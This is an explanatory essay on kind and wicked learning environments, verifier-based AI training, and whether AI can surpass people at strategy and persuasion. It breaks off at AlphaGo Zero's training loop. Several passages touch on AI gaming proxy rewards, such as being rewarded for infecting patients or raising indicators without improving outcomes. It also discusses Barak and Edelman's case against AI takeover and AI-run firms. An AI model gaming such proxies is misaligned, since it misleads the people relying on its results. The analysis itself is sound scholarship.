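# Kind and wicked learning environments: do people and AI systems depend on feedback in the same way?

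## When experience produces skill

A learning environment is the set of conditions under which someone or something learns a task: the cues available, the outcomes the learner sees, and how soon and how accurately that feedback arrives. Psychologists have studied these conditions since at least the 1970s, largely to explain why long experience makes some professionals experts but leaves others no more skilled than beginners, only more confident. AI researchers now use similar terms for the tasks on which their systems improve fastest.

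The standard cautionary example is a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its first stages. He believed the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before predicting who would fall ill. His predictions always came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid. Lewis Thomas, a medical author, told the story in 1983 and called him "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary". Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell it as a case of experience that teaches the wrong lesson. The physician had plenty of clear feedback, but he never saw how the same patients would have fared had he not touched them.

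### Two schools and a joint answer

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009) reports the result of several years Kahneman and Klein spent looking for their disagreements about expert judgement. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist at Princeton, belonged to the "heuristics and biases" school, whose members run experiments in which intuition goes wrong and expect simple formulas to outperform experts. As a young man in the Israeli army, he had interviewed candidates for officer training and watched them in field tests, and each time he felt he knew how the candidate would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. He still felt the same confidence after seeing the figures, and he later named it the illusion of validity.

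Gary Klein worked in "naturalistic decision making", the study of how experienced people make decisions in the field. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied commanders of fire crews, who have no time to list options and compare them. Usually a commander considered only one plan, the first plausible one that came to mind, although the researchers had expected him to weigh two. He imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work in that fire, changed it if it fell short, and moved to the next most plausible plan only if he could not easily fix the first.

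The two men's agreement starts from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue brings back information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. By one estimate, chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Interviewers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular incidents. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

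If intuition is recognition, it deserves trust only when the environment contains valid cues and the person has had an adequate chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein describe that chance as prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Under these conditions, they expect anyone with enough talent to develop skill. Validity means how stable the relation is between observable cues and later events or the results of actions. A burning building very likely gives some sign before it collapses. The future price of a share probably has no such public sign, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. Kahneman and Klein rate the validity of share prices as close to zero. They rate long-range political events the same way, based on Philip Tetlock's study of expert forecasters.

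Validity has a numerical counterpart, R_e, which measures how well the full set of available cues predicts the outcome. It limits what any judge can achieve over time. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, take it from the tradition of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose followers build one statistical model of the judge and another of the task. For a fair coin, R_e is zero, so a run of correct calls is luck.

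Outside the laboratory, nobody has the full set of cues, so people often infer low validity from experts' repeated failures, roughly as Kahneman and Klein do for politics. This inference is risky, since experts can also fail because nobody tells them clearly when they were wrong. Unlike people calling coin flips, those experts would benefit from better feedback.

To judge an intuition, their own or someone else's, people do better to look at the environment and the judge's history of learning in it than at how confident the judge feels. Confidence often depends on how well the pieces of evidence agree, so weak evidence that keeps repeating itself produces too much confidence. Correct and mistaken intuitions also feel alike to the person who has them. In a puzzle Kahneman and Klein use to illustrate this, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball.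 The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 cents springs to mind. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90 percent at somewhat less selective universities, although quickly adding the two prices exposes the mistake.

### Skill comes in pieces

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, pointed out that decision researchers mostly studied experts on behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists studied experts in static domains, such as physics. He suggested that the two schools reached different conclusions because they studied different domains.

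His review of the evidence found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Features that favoured good performance included predictable outcomes, ample experience, good feedback and material that does not change while the expert examines it. These features tend to occur together, so the lists alone cannot show which of them accounts for the expertise.

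Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that a professional is skilled at some tasks and not at others, and they think it is the norm in professional life. An auditor who is good with accounts receivable may do much less well with signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, divided a single audit judgement into several components, such as cue selection, and task-specific knowledge may help experienced auditors with some components more than with others.

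Two tasks can look so alike that outsiders take them for one. Larrick and Feiler explain that financial analysts can value a company's shares reasonably well because earnings, market growth and a few other cues point to a figure on which most analysts converge. Predicting how the price will move from there is close to impossible over a large sample, because analysts compete with one another and any cue that works is soon reflected in the price. Similarly, a professional American football team's scouts can pick future talent far better than novices could, but no team reliably picks better than the others.

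Kahneman thought that overconfidence, which had interested him since his time in the army, came partly from confidence carrying over from one kind of judgement to another. A psychotherapist or an intelligence analyst gets ample feedback on short-range judgements and becomes rightly confident in them, then feels the same confidence about long-range judgements, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Structural engineers and weather forecasters typically decline questions outside their competence and know which colleague to ask, and Klein thought that clear feedback and direct consequences for error had something to do with it. In either case, a comparison between people and machines has to name the task, because "medicine" and "finance" are too broad.

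### Kind and wicked environments

The terms "kind" and "wicked" come from *Educating Intuition* (2001), by the psychologist Robin Hogarth. In a kind learning environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes directly to the right actions or judgements, while in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or missing. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, Hogarth (2002) added that feedback should be timely, and traced the distinction to his 1978 work with Hillel Einhorn on how people's own actions distort what they learn. For example, someone who smiles at an acquaintance and gets a smile back may conclude that the acquaintance likes them, even though the acquaintance might not have smiled unprompted.

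Hogarth's usual example of professionals in a wicked environment is emergency-room physicians. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* reproduces the passage about them from his 2001 book. Patients with minor complaints go home to their own doctors, and the seriously ill move to another ward, so the staff who made the first decision rarely see how it turned out.

These definitions use one name for feedback that is slow, absent or false. The 2015 framework is narrower and more exact. Hogarth and colleagues drop the usual statistical assumption that a sample is drawn at random from the population of interest, and they distinguish two settings. A person acquires knowledge in the learning setting (L) and applies it in the target setting (T). An environment is kind when the information in L matches that in T apart from random error, and wicked when the mismatch is systematic.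 They illustrate six possibilities with a personnel manager who tests job candidates, sees how the people she hired perform, and uses the relation between test score (X) and performance (Y) to choose among new candidates.

Cases A and B are both kind environments. In case A, the settings match exactly (L = T). The correlation between X and Y is 1.0, so a score predicts a new candidate's performance without error. In case B, the settings match approximately (L ≈ T). Candidates with higher scores mostly perform better, but chance scatters the points into an ellipse around the line.

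Cases C to F are wicked. In case C, the learning setting is only part of the target setting, L ⊂ T. The manager has hired nobody who scored below 10, so she has no record of how low scorers would have done. She can guess by assuming that the relation between score and performance stays linear below 10, but she cannot check this from her records. Survivorship bias arises in the same way, when people overestimate entrepreneurs' chance of success because they don't see the ones who failed. In case D, the target setting is only part of the learning setting, T ⊂ L. The local university has lowered its admission standards and candidates with high scores no longer apply, but the manager doesn't know this and still relies on what she learnt from the old pool.

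In case E, L and T overlap only in part, for systematic reasons. For example, everyone the manager hires gets an excellent mentor, their performance rises, and she credits the test. The typhoid ward is another example, because the physician's examination caused the outcome he had predicted. Case E can also result from C and D together, as when an employer hires only high scorers from a pool that has changed without her knowledge. Case F is the extreme, in which L and T have nothing in common, as when the manager judges candidates by their physical appearance, which has no bearing on the job.

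A longer career doesn't necessarily fix any of these problems. Random error averages out as cases accumulate, but a systematic gap can persist. People also tend to assume that the two settings match, and even a manager who knows that observations are missing may have no sound way to fill them in. Sometimes the learner's caution keeps the gap open. A manager who drops a new process after a bad first result will never collect the evidence that could have changed her mind. This is known as the hot stove effect.

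Larrick and Feiler describe how selling out hides some of the demand from a retail manager. A manager with goods left over knows exactly how many customers wanted them, but one who sells out knows only that demand was higher than the stock. In experiments, people who learnt from sales figures limited in this way underestimated average demand, even when they were trained in the principles of supply and rewarded for accuracy.

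Selectors of elite athletes face a strong form of case E. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* describes how the athletes they choose receive coaching, funding and starts, while those they reject often lose the conditions they need to produce comparable evidence. The selectors' choices therefore look good when they later compare the two groups.

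### Noise, loose structure and wicked problems

The same article on sport mistakenly credits the kind and wicked pair to Kahneman and Klein. The mistake is easy to make because they borrow both the example of the physician and the word "wicked" from Hogarth. Their own scale runs from high to low validity. Low validity is different from wickedness, since an environment can have either one without the other.

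A person who calls coin flips and sees each one land is in a kind environment with zero validity, and can soon learn, correctly, that the flips are unpredictable. The physician observed a very strong regularity, but he had caused it himself. With enough noise, a manager in case B may even predict worse than one in case C, as Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge. But the manager in case B still learns correctly that the test predicts little, and she can lower her confidence to match. The remedy for noise is more cases or a better test. In the wicked cases, somebody has to change what the learner observes. For instance, the manager could hire a few low scorers to see how they perform, or the physician could wash his hands.

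The two ideas are hard to tell apart in case F. If a test's scores had no relation to performance, a chart of the two would look just like a chart of physical appearance against performance. The cases differ in what the manager has had a chance to find out. If she records appearance and performance together, she will discover that looks do not matter, and her environment is then kind.

A good poker player loses many hands, yet Kahneman and Klein count poker as highly valid, along with bridge and warfare, because the best moves reliably improve the odds. Players get better at finding favourable bets, although skill never guarantees that the next bet will win. Practice may therefore build skill even in an uncertain activity where experts are often wrong, provided the learner sees enough outcomes to distinguish skill from luck.

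Another related term is the ill-structured domain, where cases that share a name differ greatly. Solving a quadratic equation works the same way every time, but "competitive advantage" looks different in each firm that has it. Commoncog, a publication on business expertise, argues that this property is independent of kindness. Someone in a well-structured domain may never learn how their work turned out, while someone in an ill-structured one can record each decision and the reasons for it, then review them when the result comes in, as many investors do. On this reading, kindness depends mainly on how learning is arranged, which people can partly choose. A journal can preserve what an investor thought at the time, but it cannot show how an investment they did not make would have turned out or add valid cues to share prices.

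"Wicked problems" are different from wicked learning environments. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber gave the classic account in 1973, describing them as public policy problems that have no definitive statement and no point at which the work is finished. Each is unique and can be seen as a symptom of another problem. Diagnosing typhoid was not a wicked problem in this sense, because it had a definite question and answer, but the ward was still a wicked environment for learning to do it. Planners who face a wicked problem usually lack a kind environment too, because they cannot test different plans on the same city under the same conditions. Even perfect records would not remove the difficulty, since people who disagree about what counts as a solution will disagree about what the records show.

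### What a machine needs in order to practise

Comparing the two literatures requires three terms from machine learning. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system makes attempts and receives a score for each, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A verifier is a procedure that scores an attempt as good or bad, and an automatic verifier does so without human judgement. The usual example is unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code does its job and return a pass or a fail. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasts them with writing, whose quality is much harder to judge explicitly (April 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026). A simulator is a model of a task in which a learner can make and repeat attempts without acting in the real world.

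Karpathy had set out the underlying idea the previous autumn in a short post, *Verifiability* (quoted in Willison, 16 November 2025). He wrote that conventional software automates what a programmer can specify, whereas the new kind automates what someone can verify, because training can search for a neural network that does well by any measure it is given. Success depends on how far a system can "practice" a task, which requires an environment that is resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). Where a task fails these requirements, Karpathy thinks developers must hope that ability generalises from other training, or fall back on weaker means such as imitation.

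Ten years earlier, the psychologists Larrick and Feiler had described much the same environment for people. They wrote that the kindest environment for an individual learner resembles a video game. A player who misjudges a leap and falls can start again at once, make many attempts in a short time, and see clearly how each one ended. These features match Karpathy's requirements almost one for one. Larrick and Feiler also include a feature that his list lacks. The game's designers built it on systematic regularities with salient cues, so the player has something to learn.

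Besides their conditions for human skill, Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building an algorithm that can stand in for human judgement. The builder needs confidence that the list of variables is adequate, a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, a ratio of benefit to cost that justifies the effort, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. They had in mind the kind of statistical prediction formulas that had often outperformed clinicians, not systems that learn by trial. The table compares their two lists with Karpathy's.

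| What the learner needs | Skilled intuition in people | A prediction algorithm | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something regular to learn | Valid cues | An adequate list of variables | Not listed |
| A measure of success | Rapid, unequivocal feedback | A reliable, measurable criterion | An automated reward |
| Enough examples | Prolonged practice | A body of similar cases | Many attempts at low cost |
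| A fresh start after each attempt | Not listed | Not listed | Resettable |
| Stability over time | Implied by valid cues | Little chance that change makes it obsolete | Not listed |

The three lists overlap most on the measure of success, which each includes in a different form. People need feedback quickly, presumably because they forget what they did and why. A formula doesn't need quick feedback, since its builder can use archived cases whose outcomes are already known. A reinforcement learning system needs a score that doesn't depend on a human judge, because training involves more attempts than a person could mark. All three lists also require more than one or two examples, though people have some advantage here. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for a chess master, but they note that most skills take less, and that a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands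 of examples.

Resetting appears only in Karpathy's list because of the kind of task involved. A formula that predicts rain does not change the weather, so past records are enough to learn from. A learner that acts changes what happens next, so it has to return to the same position to find out whether another action would have done better. Fire commanders cannot replay a fire, but they partly compensate by fighting many fires and by imagining and discussing many more.

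Karpathy's list has no counterpart to validity, so a task can meet all its conditions without practice producing skill. A program that flips a virtual coin is resettable, efficient and rewardable, but no amount of practice on it will teach a system to predict the next flip. The omission matters little in mathematics and programming, where the score depends on the quality of the attempt. It matters more for tasks such as predicting share prices, where scoring is easy but the cues may be worthless. The list also omits stability. A reset returns the learner to the old conditions, which helps only if they still resemble the conditions in which the system will work.

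None of the three lists explicitly includes representative feedback as a condition. Kahneman and Klein come closest, saying that people with enough experience and rapid feedback will find simple, valid cues, except in Hogarth's wicked environments. The typhoid physician would have met most of the other conditions. He had many cases with a clear result in each, and a computer could have scored his forecasts automatically against the hospital's records. But he spread the disease with his unwashed hands, which made his forecasts come true, so training a system on that score would have rewarded it for infecting patients.

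Karpathy's own examples of verifiable tasks raise the same difficulty. Alongside mathematics and code, he lists the amount of time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure that time exactly, but if what matters is whether viewers were glad to have watched, it is a proxy, a measurable quantity used as feedback in place of the outcome that matters.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only to skilled intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. People who lack it can still calculate, consult a textbook or reason slowly. Larrick and Feiler stress that medical students first learn what thousands of past studies have established, and only then learn from their own patients. Poor feedback on a task is therefore a reason to distrust hunches about it, but does not by itself show that no person or machine can do the task well.

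People sometimes build a kind environment where the world does not provide one. Flight simulators let trainee pilots practice handling rare emergencies without suffering the consequences of their mistakes. Hogarth and colleagues report experiments in which participants watched a simulator show the outcomes of a random process one after another, then answered probability questions that people usually get wrong. Their answers were quite accurate, and they were confident in them. Such a simulator lets a person or a program start over and try again with little effort or risk. The simulator is itself a learning setting whose target is the real task, so one that systematically leaves something out puts its user in case C.

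## The argument that AI needs a checker, and the reply that people do too

AI systems have advanced furthest where a machine can score their attempts. Sceptics infer that they will stay weak at long-range strategy and persuasion, where a machine cannot. The argument has four steps, in which "superhuman" means better than the best people at a task:

1. AI systems have become superhuman at tasks, such as chess and Go, where a machine can score attempts cheaply and exactly.
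2. AI systems can become superhuman only at tasks of that kind.
3. Nobody can score attempts at long-range strategy or persuasion cheaply and exactly.
4. Therefore, AI systems will not become superhuman at long-range strategy or persuasion.

Verifier dependence is the general form of the claim that AI needs a checker. It holds that a learner, whether a person or a machine, becomes highly skilled only at tasks where someone or something can score its attempts reliably, easily and often. Most of the dispute is about whether such scoring is necessary.

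### Wei's verifier's law

AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) starts from the fact that some tasks take much longer to do than to check. Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Preparation can sometimes make checking easier, as when someone writes an answer key for a mathematics competition or thorough test cases for a program.

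Wei's law is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a checker can judge a solution within seconds;
- it can judge many solutions at the same time;
- its verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution;
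- it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Karpathy and Wei both require speed and volume, and Wei adds agreement and accuracy. Wei explains the law by arguing that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step provides a lot of information about how to improve. The law's condition that a task be "possible to solve" excludes coin flips.

A sceptic needs more than this law. Even if AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, it may also solve others, and "proportional" implies only that training will be harder where checking is harder. Wei's evidence also has a gap, which he partly acknowledges. He observes that most AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems, are easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular.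 But if researchers mostly build tests that are easy to score, their results cannot show how AI does at everything else, just as the personnel manager who never hired a low scorer could not learn how low scorers would have performed.

There is better evidence that strategy is hard to score. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision Making* (2024) lists delayed and noisy feedback among the reasons that strategic decisions are difficult, along with high stakes, novelty and many interacting parts. A ten-year corporate plan lacks nearly all of Wei's properties. Experts disagree about what a good plan looks like, a firm can carry out only one at a time, and the result comes late and depends heavily on luck.

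This could change if somebody builds a measure of good strategizing. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest. It also warns that if strategy scholars don't define good strategizing precisely enough to test, other disciplines will, and will build a thinner definition into managers' tools. Strategy would then have a checker, but it would score only a proxy for good strategizing.

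Persuasion provides quick feedback only in some cases. An experimenter can ask people what they believe before and after a short conversation and score the persuader the same day. A campaign meant to change how a country votes next year has no comparably quick measure of success.

### The parity reply

The parity reply applies the sceptics' standard to people:

1. People become skilled only where they get good feedback on regularities they can learn.
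2. Long-range strategists and persuaders rarely get such feedback.
3. Therefore, they may be weak at these tasks despite long experience.

If this is right, lacking a checker does not by itself favour people over machines. The opening premise is too strong, since Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only to intuition. But poor feedback affects deliberate reasoning too. For example, a chief executive who never learns which of her arguments were wrong has little reason to stop using them.

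Someone who accepts the reply can conclude either that nobody, human or machine, can gain much advantage in strategy or persuasion, or the opposite, that human performance in these fields is easy to beat.

The conclusion depends on R_e, which measures how well the full set of available cues predicts the outcome. Suppose, using invented figures, that experts' forecasts in some field correlate at 0.15 with outcomes. If the best possible use of the cues would give 0.2, the experts are already close to the limit and no machine can do much better. If it would give 0.7, the experts have missed most of the regularity, and a system that found it would easily beat them. The experts' record is the same in both cases. Even in the second case, the machine would need some way to learn what the experts had missed, and the reply that people need a checker too does not provide one.

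### Barak and Edelman on strategy

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, defend a version of the first conclusion. They argue against the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems with long-term goals of their own overpower humanity. They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI system that can plan over years, but they deny that it would have much advantage over people at long-term planning.

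Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a distinction between work that people can judge on its own merits and strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out. Software, artworks and scientific papers are examples of the first, while a plan to maximise a company's value over the next decade, or a country's GDP over the next generation, is an example of the second. They count designing a bridge as short-term work, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design for stability before anyone builds it. The distinction therefore depends less on how long the outcome takes than on whether an early test can substitute for it. The same occupation can also include both kinds of work. One reader of the essay pointed out that mathematicians pursue programmes that take decades to produce results, while many companies are trying to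 do well next quarter.

Barak and Edelman expect little advantage mainly because many real systems become unpredictable beyond some finite horizon, which they loosely call chaos. Over a few days, an elaborate weather model beats a simple one by a wide margin. The margin shrinks as the horizon lengthens, until even the best model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect the same in business and politics, where many hard-to-predict people affect one another. Extra intelligence would then bring large gains at middling horizons but very small ones for long-term strategy.

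Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests as support. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for Swedish men, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent.

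They also argue that if a system in training receives a score only after a long sequence of actions, and each action has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of a useful score falls exponentially with the length of the sequence. With a 1 percent risk at each step, about 37 percent of attempts avoid a dead end for 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 do so for 1,000. Resetting helps programs that learn board games but is impossible in the real world.

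This argument was stronger in 2022, when Barak and Edelman could write that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now make "reasoning models", as Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, by first training a language model to imitate human text and then applying reinforcement learning to set problems. Starting with imitation makes attempts less likely to fail. If it cuts the risk of failure at each step from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, 37 percent of attempts survive 1,000 steps. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, so imitation makes longer tasks feasible but doesn't remove the limit. It also doesn't help with strategies that take ten years to score.

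Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and makes suggestions, explaining each in terms of a measure that people understand. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People make the decisions and evaluate the results. An AI chief executive chooses a whole long-term strategy, for which there may be no short explanation, just as the only justification for sacrificing a queen in chess may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. The firm benefits only if it keeps following the strategy, so its owners have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman find AI advisers plausible. They see little or no evidence that the elaborate strategies that would justify an AI chief executive bring benefits, and they doubt that a board would trust an AI that much.

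They therefore think the relevant contest is between long-term AI and people helped by short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI-run firm to have at most a small advantage, since both can buy the same engineering and analysis.

### Objections to the essay and the authors' replies

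The two authors also posted the essay on a discussion forum, where readers disputed most of its steps. One objected that the results of chaos theory hold for systems whose states stay within bounds, whereas wealth and technology have grown for a long time and are far from any physical limit, so long-range planning may be possible even where details are unpredictable. Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple baseline captures best, and a chaotic part, which in the long run is just noise. He added that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. The reader remained unconvinced without a more rigorous statement of the argument. Barak's reply holds only if simple rules capture nearly everything predictable about, say, the growth of companies, and neither person offered data on that.

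Another reader thought the essay was wrong about what peaks at middling horizons. In this reader's view, the benefit of a little more intelligence peaks there, but the skill needed to forecast as well as possible probably keeps rising with the horizon, because even very chaotic systems have structure that is hard to find. This supports Barak and Edelman's "sweet spot" but undermines the idea that bounded skill is enough at longer horizons.

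Several readers rejected the inference from the Swedish scores. They argued that firms also select executives for other qualities, which lowers their average test score even if intelligence helps at every level, and that differences among people are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range. Edelman conceded that this might be the weakest point in the essay and that good evidence on intelligence and long-term planning was hard to find. He added that even if brighter executives do better, short-term AI might provide the same benefit.

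One reader also objected that a human leader can take in far less information than an AI. The head of Amazon might read 1,000 pages of reports in a day, all heavily condensed by other people, while an AI chief executive could work from the company's raw data, which the reader estimated to be more than ten million times as much. If short-term AI systems condense the data for a human executive, she still bases her decision on a tiny fraction of it. If their analysis settles the decision, she is superfluous, and the firm has in effect combined short-term systems into a long-term planner. This is a serious problem for the contest between the two firms, because it is no longer clear which of them a firm with a human figurehead counts as.

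One reader came close to the parity reply. He noted that some people in the field accept that AI systems will be worse at long-horizon tasks than at short ones, but point out that the same is true of people, so the difference is unlikely to be a major disadvantage for AI. He himself thought that most planning consists of short stretches of ordinary reasoning about the distant future, and that language models trained only to predict the next word had already learned a good deal about how events unfold over long periods. Barak replied with a prediction that an AI that drives from New York to Los Angeles will divide the trip into many short legs, each with progress that people can recognise, and will not learn by setting out repeatedly and receiving a reward only on arrival. The two positions are compatible, and if both are right, much of long-range strategy is a series of tasks that somebody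 can check.

Barak and Edelman say less about persuasion. They observe that being smarter helps little when trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. Readers answered that people are much better than other dogs at getting bones from dogs, because people can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Adult voters can also follow an argument, so there are more ways to persuade them.

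### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think few real-world cognitive tasks are so constrained by human limitations that AI can far surpass people at them, as it does at chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

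In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect human forecasters to be close to the "irreducible error", the error that would remain however well someone used the available information. Machines have a decisive advantage in chess because they can calculate so much, but forecasting takes relatively simple calculation, so a well-trained team with modest tools can extract almost all the useful information from the data.

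Narayanan and Kapoor argue from a limit on forecasting accuracy that applies to everyone, as Barak and Edelman do when they appeal to chaos. This differs from the argument that AI needs a checker, because anyone can score an election forecast precisely after the votes are in, and past elections supply more cases. The argument from limits does not carry over directly to persuasion, where there is no obvious counterpart to irreducible error.

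Scott Alexander, a writer who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, objected that human abilities evolved on the African savannah. Evolution there did not select for the best possible Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts, so it would be surprising if people had reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he has misread them, because by human ability they mean what people can do with training, data and tools, including AI tools, and all of these improve. The irreducible error changes too, since better polling makes better forecasts possible.

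Their reply addresses the point about evolution but not the underlying question of how close trained teams are to the limit at any given time. It also makes the prediction harder to test, because AI can hardly outperform a team that may use any AI tool and still count as human. The original wording allows "simple automated tools", and a fair test would have to keep to that. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to the essay, compares the essay's argument to the history of chess and says its predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. Forecasting tournaments and persuasion experiments can test both predictions, but an experiment counts against the persuasion claim only if people were persuaded to act against their own interests.

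### Needing a checker to learn and needing one to act

The premise that AI needs a checker can mean that a system needs one while it learns or while it does the job. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has produced new mathematical results, needs one on the job. It repeatedly guesses and checks on a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. Wei notes that by ordinary standards this is "overfitting", since the system practises on the problem it is supposed to solve. That does no harm when the only aim is to solve that problem.

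In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes a problem that comes with its own check, such as a coding task with tests, from a set of related problems that can be checked only with privileged information, such as an answer key. Competition mathematics is an example of the second kind. Developers need the key to train a system, but the trained system then answers new problems for which no key exists.

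Nobody can check a ten-year strategy when a company adopts it. That would rule out using AI for strategy only if AI needed a checker on the job. If it needs one only to learn, its ability depends on how much skill it can learn elsewhere and apply to strategy. People learn much of their skill from schooling and smaller decisions. An AI system can also bring a great deal of prior learning. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads about 2 million tokens (short pieces of text) a year, while future systems will train on about a trillion. By those figures, a system starts its first job having read as much as the worker would in 500,000 years. (The essay gives 5 million, apparently by mistake.) It is not known how much of that reading helps with strategy.

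Even on the job, a partial check may be enough. Kim suggests that an agent can devise its own checks for parts of a problem as it works. A planner considering a new market can verify the cost estimates and whether a supplier has the capacity it claims, but not whether entering the market will pay off in ten years. These checks catch errors in a plan but cannot show that it was the right one.

### Absolute skill and relative advantage

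Chaos and irreducible error limit how well anyone can do, but in a competition the reward goes to whoever does better, and a small difference can be worth a lot. Suppose one player wins 51 percent of even-money bets against an opponent. Neither can predict any single bet much better than chance. After ten bets, the better player is ahead about 40 percent of the time, behind about 35 percent, and tied the rest. After 10,000 independent bets of equal size, the better player is ahead about 98 percent of the time.

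A low ceiling on skill therefore protects people best where decisions are few. A chief executive makes only a handful of major decisions in a career, which may be too few to show that she, or an AI system in her place, is slightly better than her rivals. The protection is weaker where decisions are frequent or where one system makes the same kind of decision for thousands of firms.

The size of AI's advantage also depends on whom it is compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind trained teams with simple tools, and Barak and Edelman people with powerful short-term AI. A system could be far better than a typical manager or campaigner and still not beat either of these groups, so all four writers could be right even if AI easily outperforms most people who do the work.

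### Evidence that would bear on each premise

Testing whether AI depends on a checker requires tasks that researchers can score a few hundred times, but not the millions of times needed for training. They could score these tasks by paying expert panels or waiting two years for results. If a system whose only scored practice was in mathematics and code beat the best people at such a task, AI would not need a checker for each task it masters, though it might still need one for some of its practice. Repeated failure at these tasks by systems that keep improving at mathematics and code would support the sceptics.

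The premise that nobody can score strategy quickly and easily would be weaker if early indicators reliably predicted long-term results. Researchers could study companies' old plans to find which measures from the first few months predicted results ten years later. They would then need to check whether the measures still predict results once someone tries to maximise them, because a system can learn to raise an indicator without improving the outcome.

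The most useful test of the parity reply would compare experienced strategists, novices and simple rules on the same decisions. If the experienced group does no better, the reply's premises look sound, but either conclusion remains possible. Adding data, training or computing power would provide evidence about the ceiling. If trained teams, statistical models and AI systems all level off at about the same error, they are probably near the limit. If one keeps improving, the others had not reached it. Barak and Edelman ask for a related experiment on how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning in models of different complexity. Their argument implies that more complex models should lose more of their advantage as noise increases.

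In the contest, the two firms would have to actually compete, with the human side's tools fixed in advance. The contest would also need many rounds, because ten would rarely be enough to detect an edge as small as one percentage point.

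## Go players and Go programs: exact feedback for both

Few tasks come closer to a perfectly kind environment than Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures its group by surrounding it. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the final count leaves no doubt about who won. Nothing depends on chance, so the position alone determines who would win if both players played perfectly, but nobody can calculate this because Go has about 10^172 possible positions.

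In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games, so it shows how well a program can learn to play from exact feedback alone.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop of four steps:

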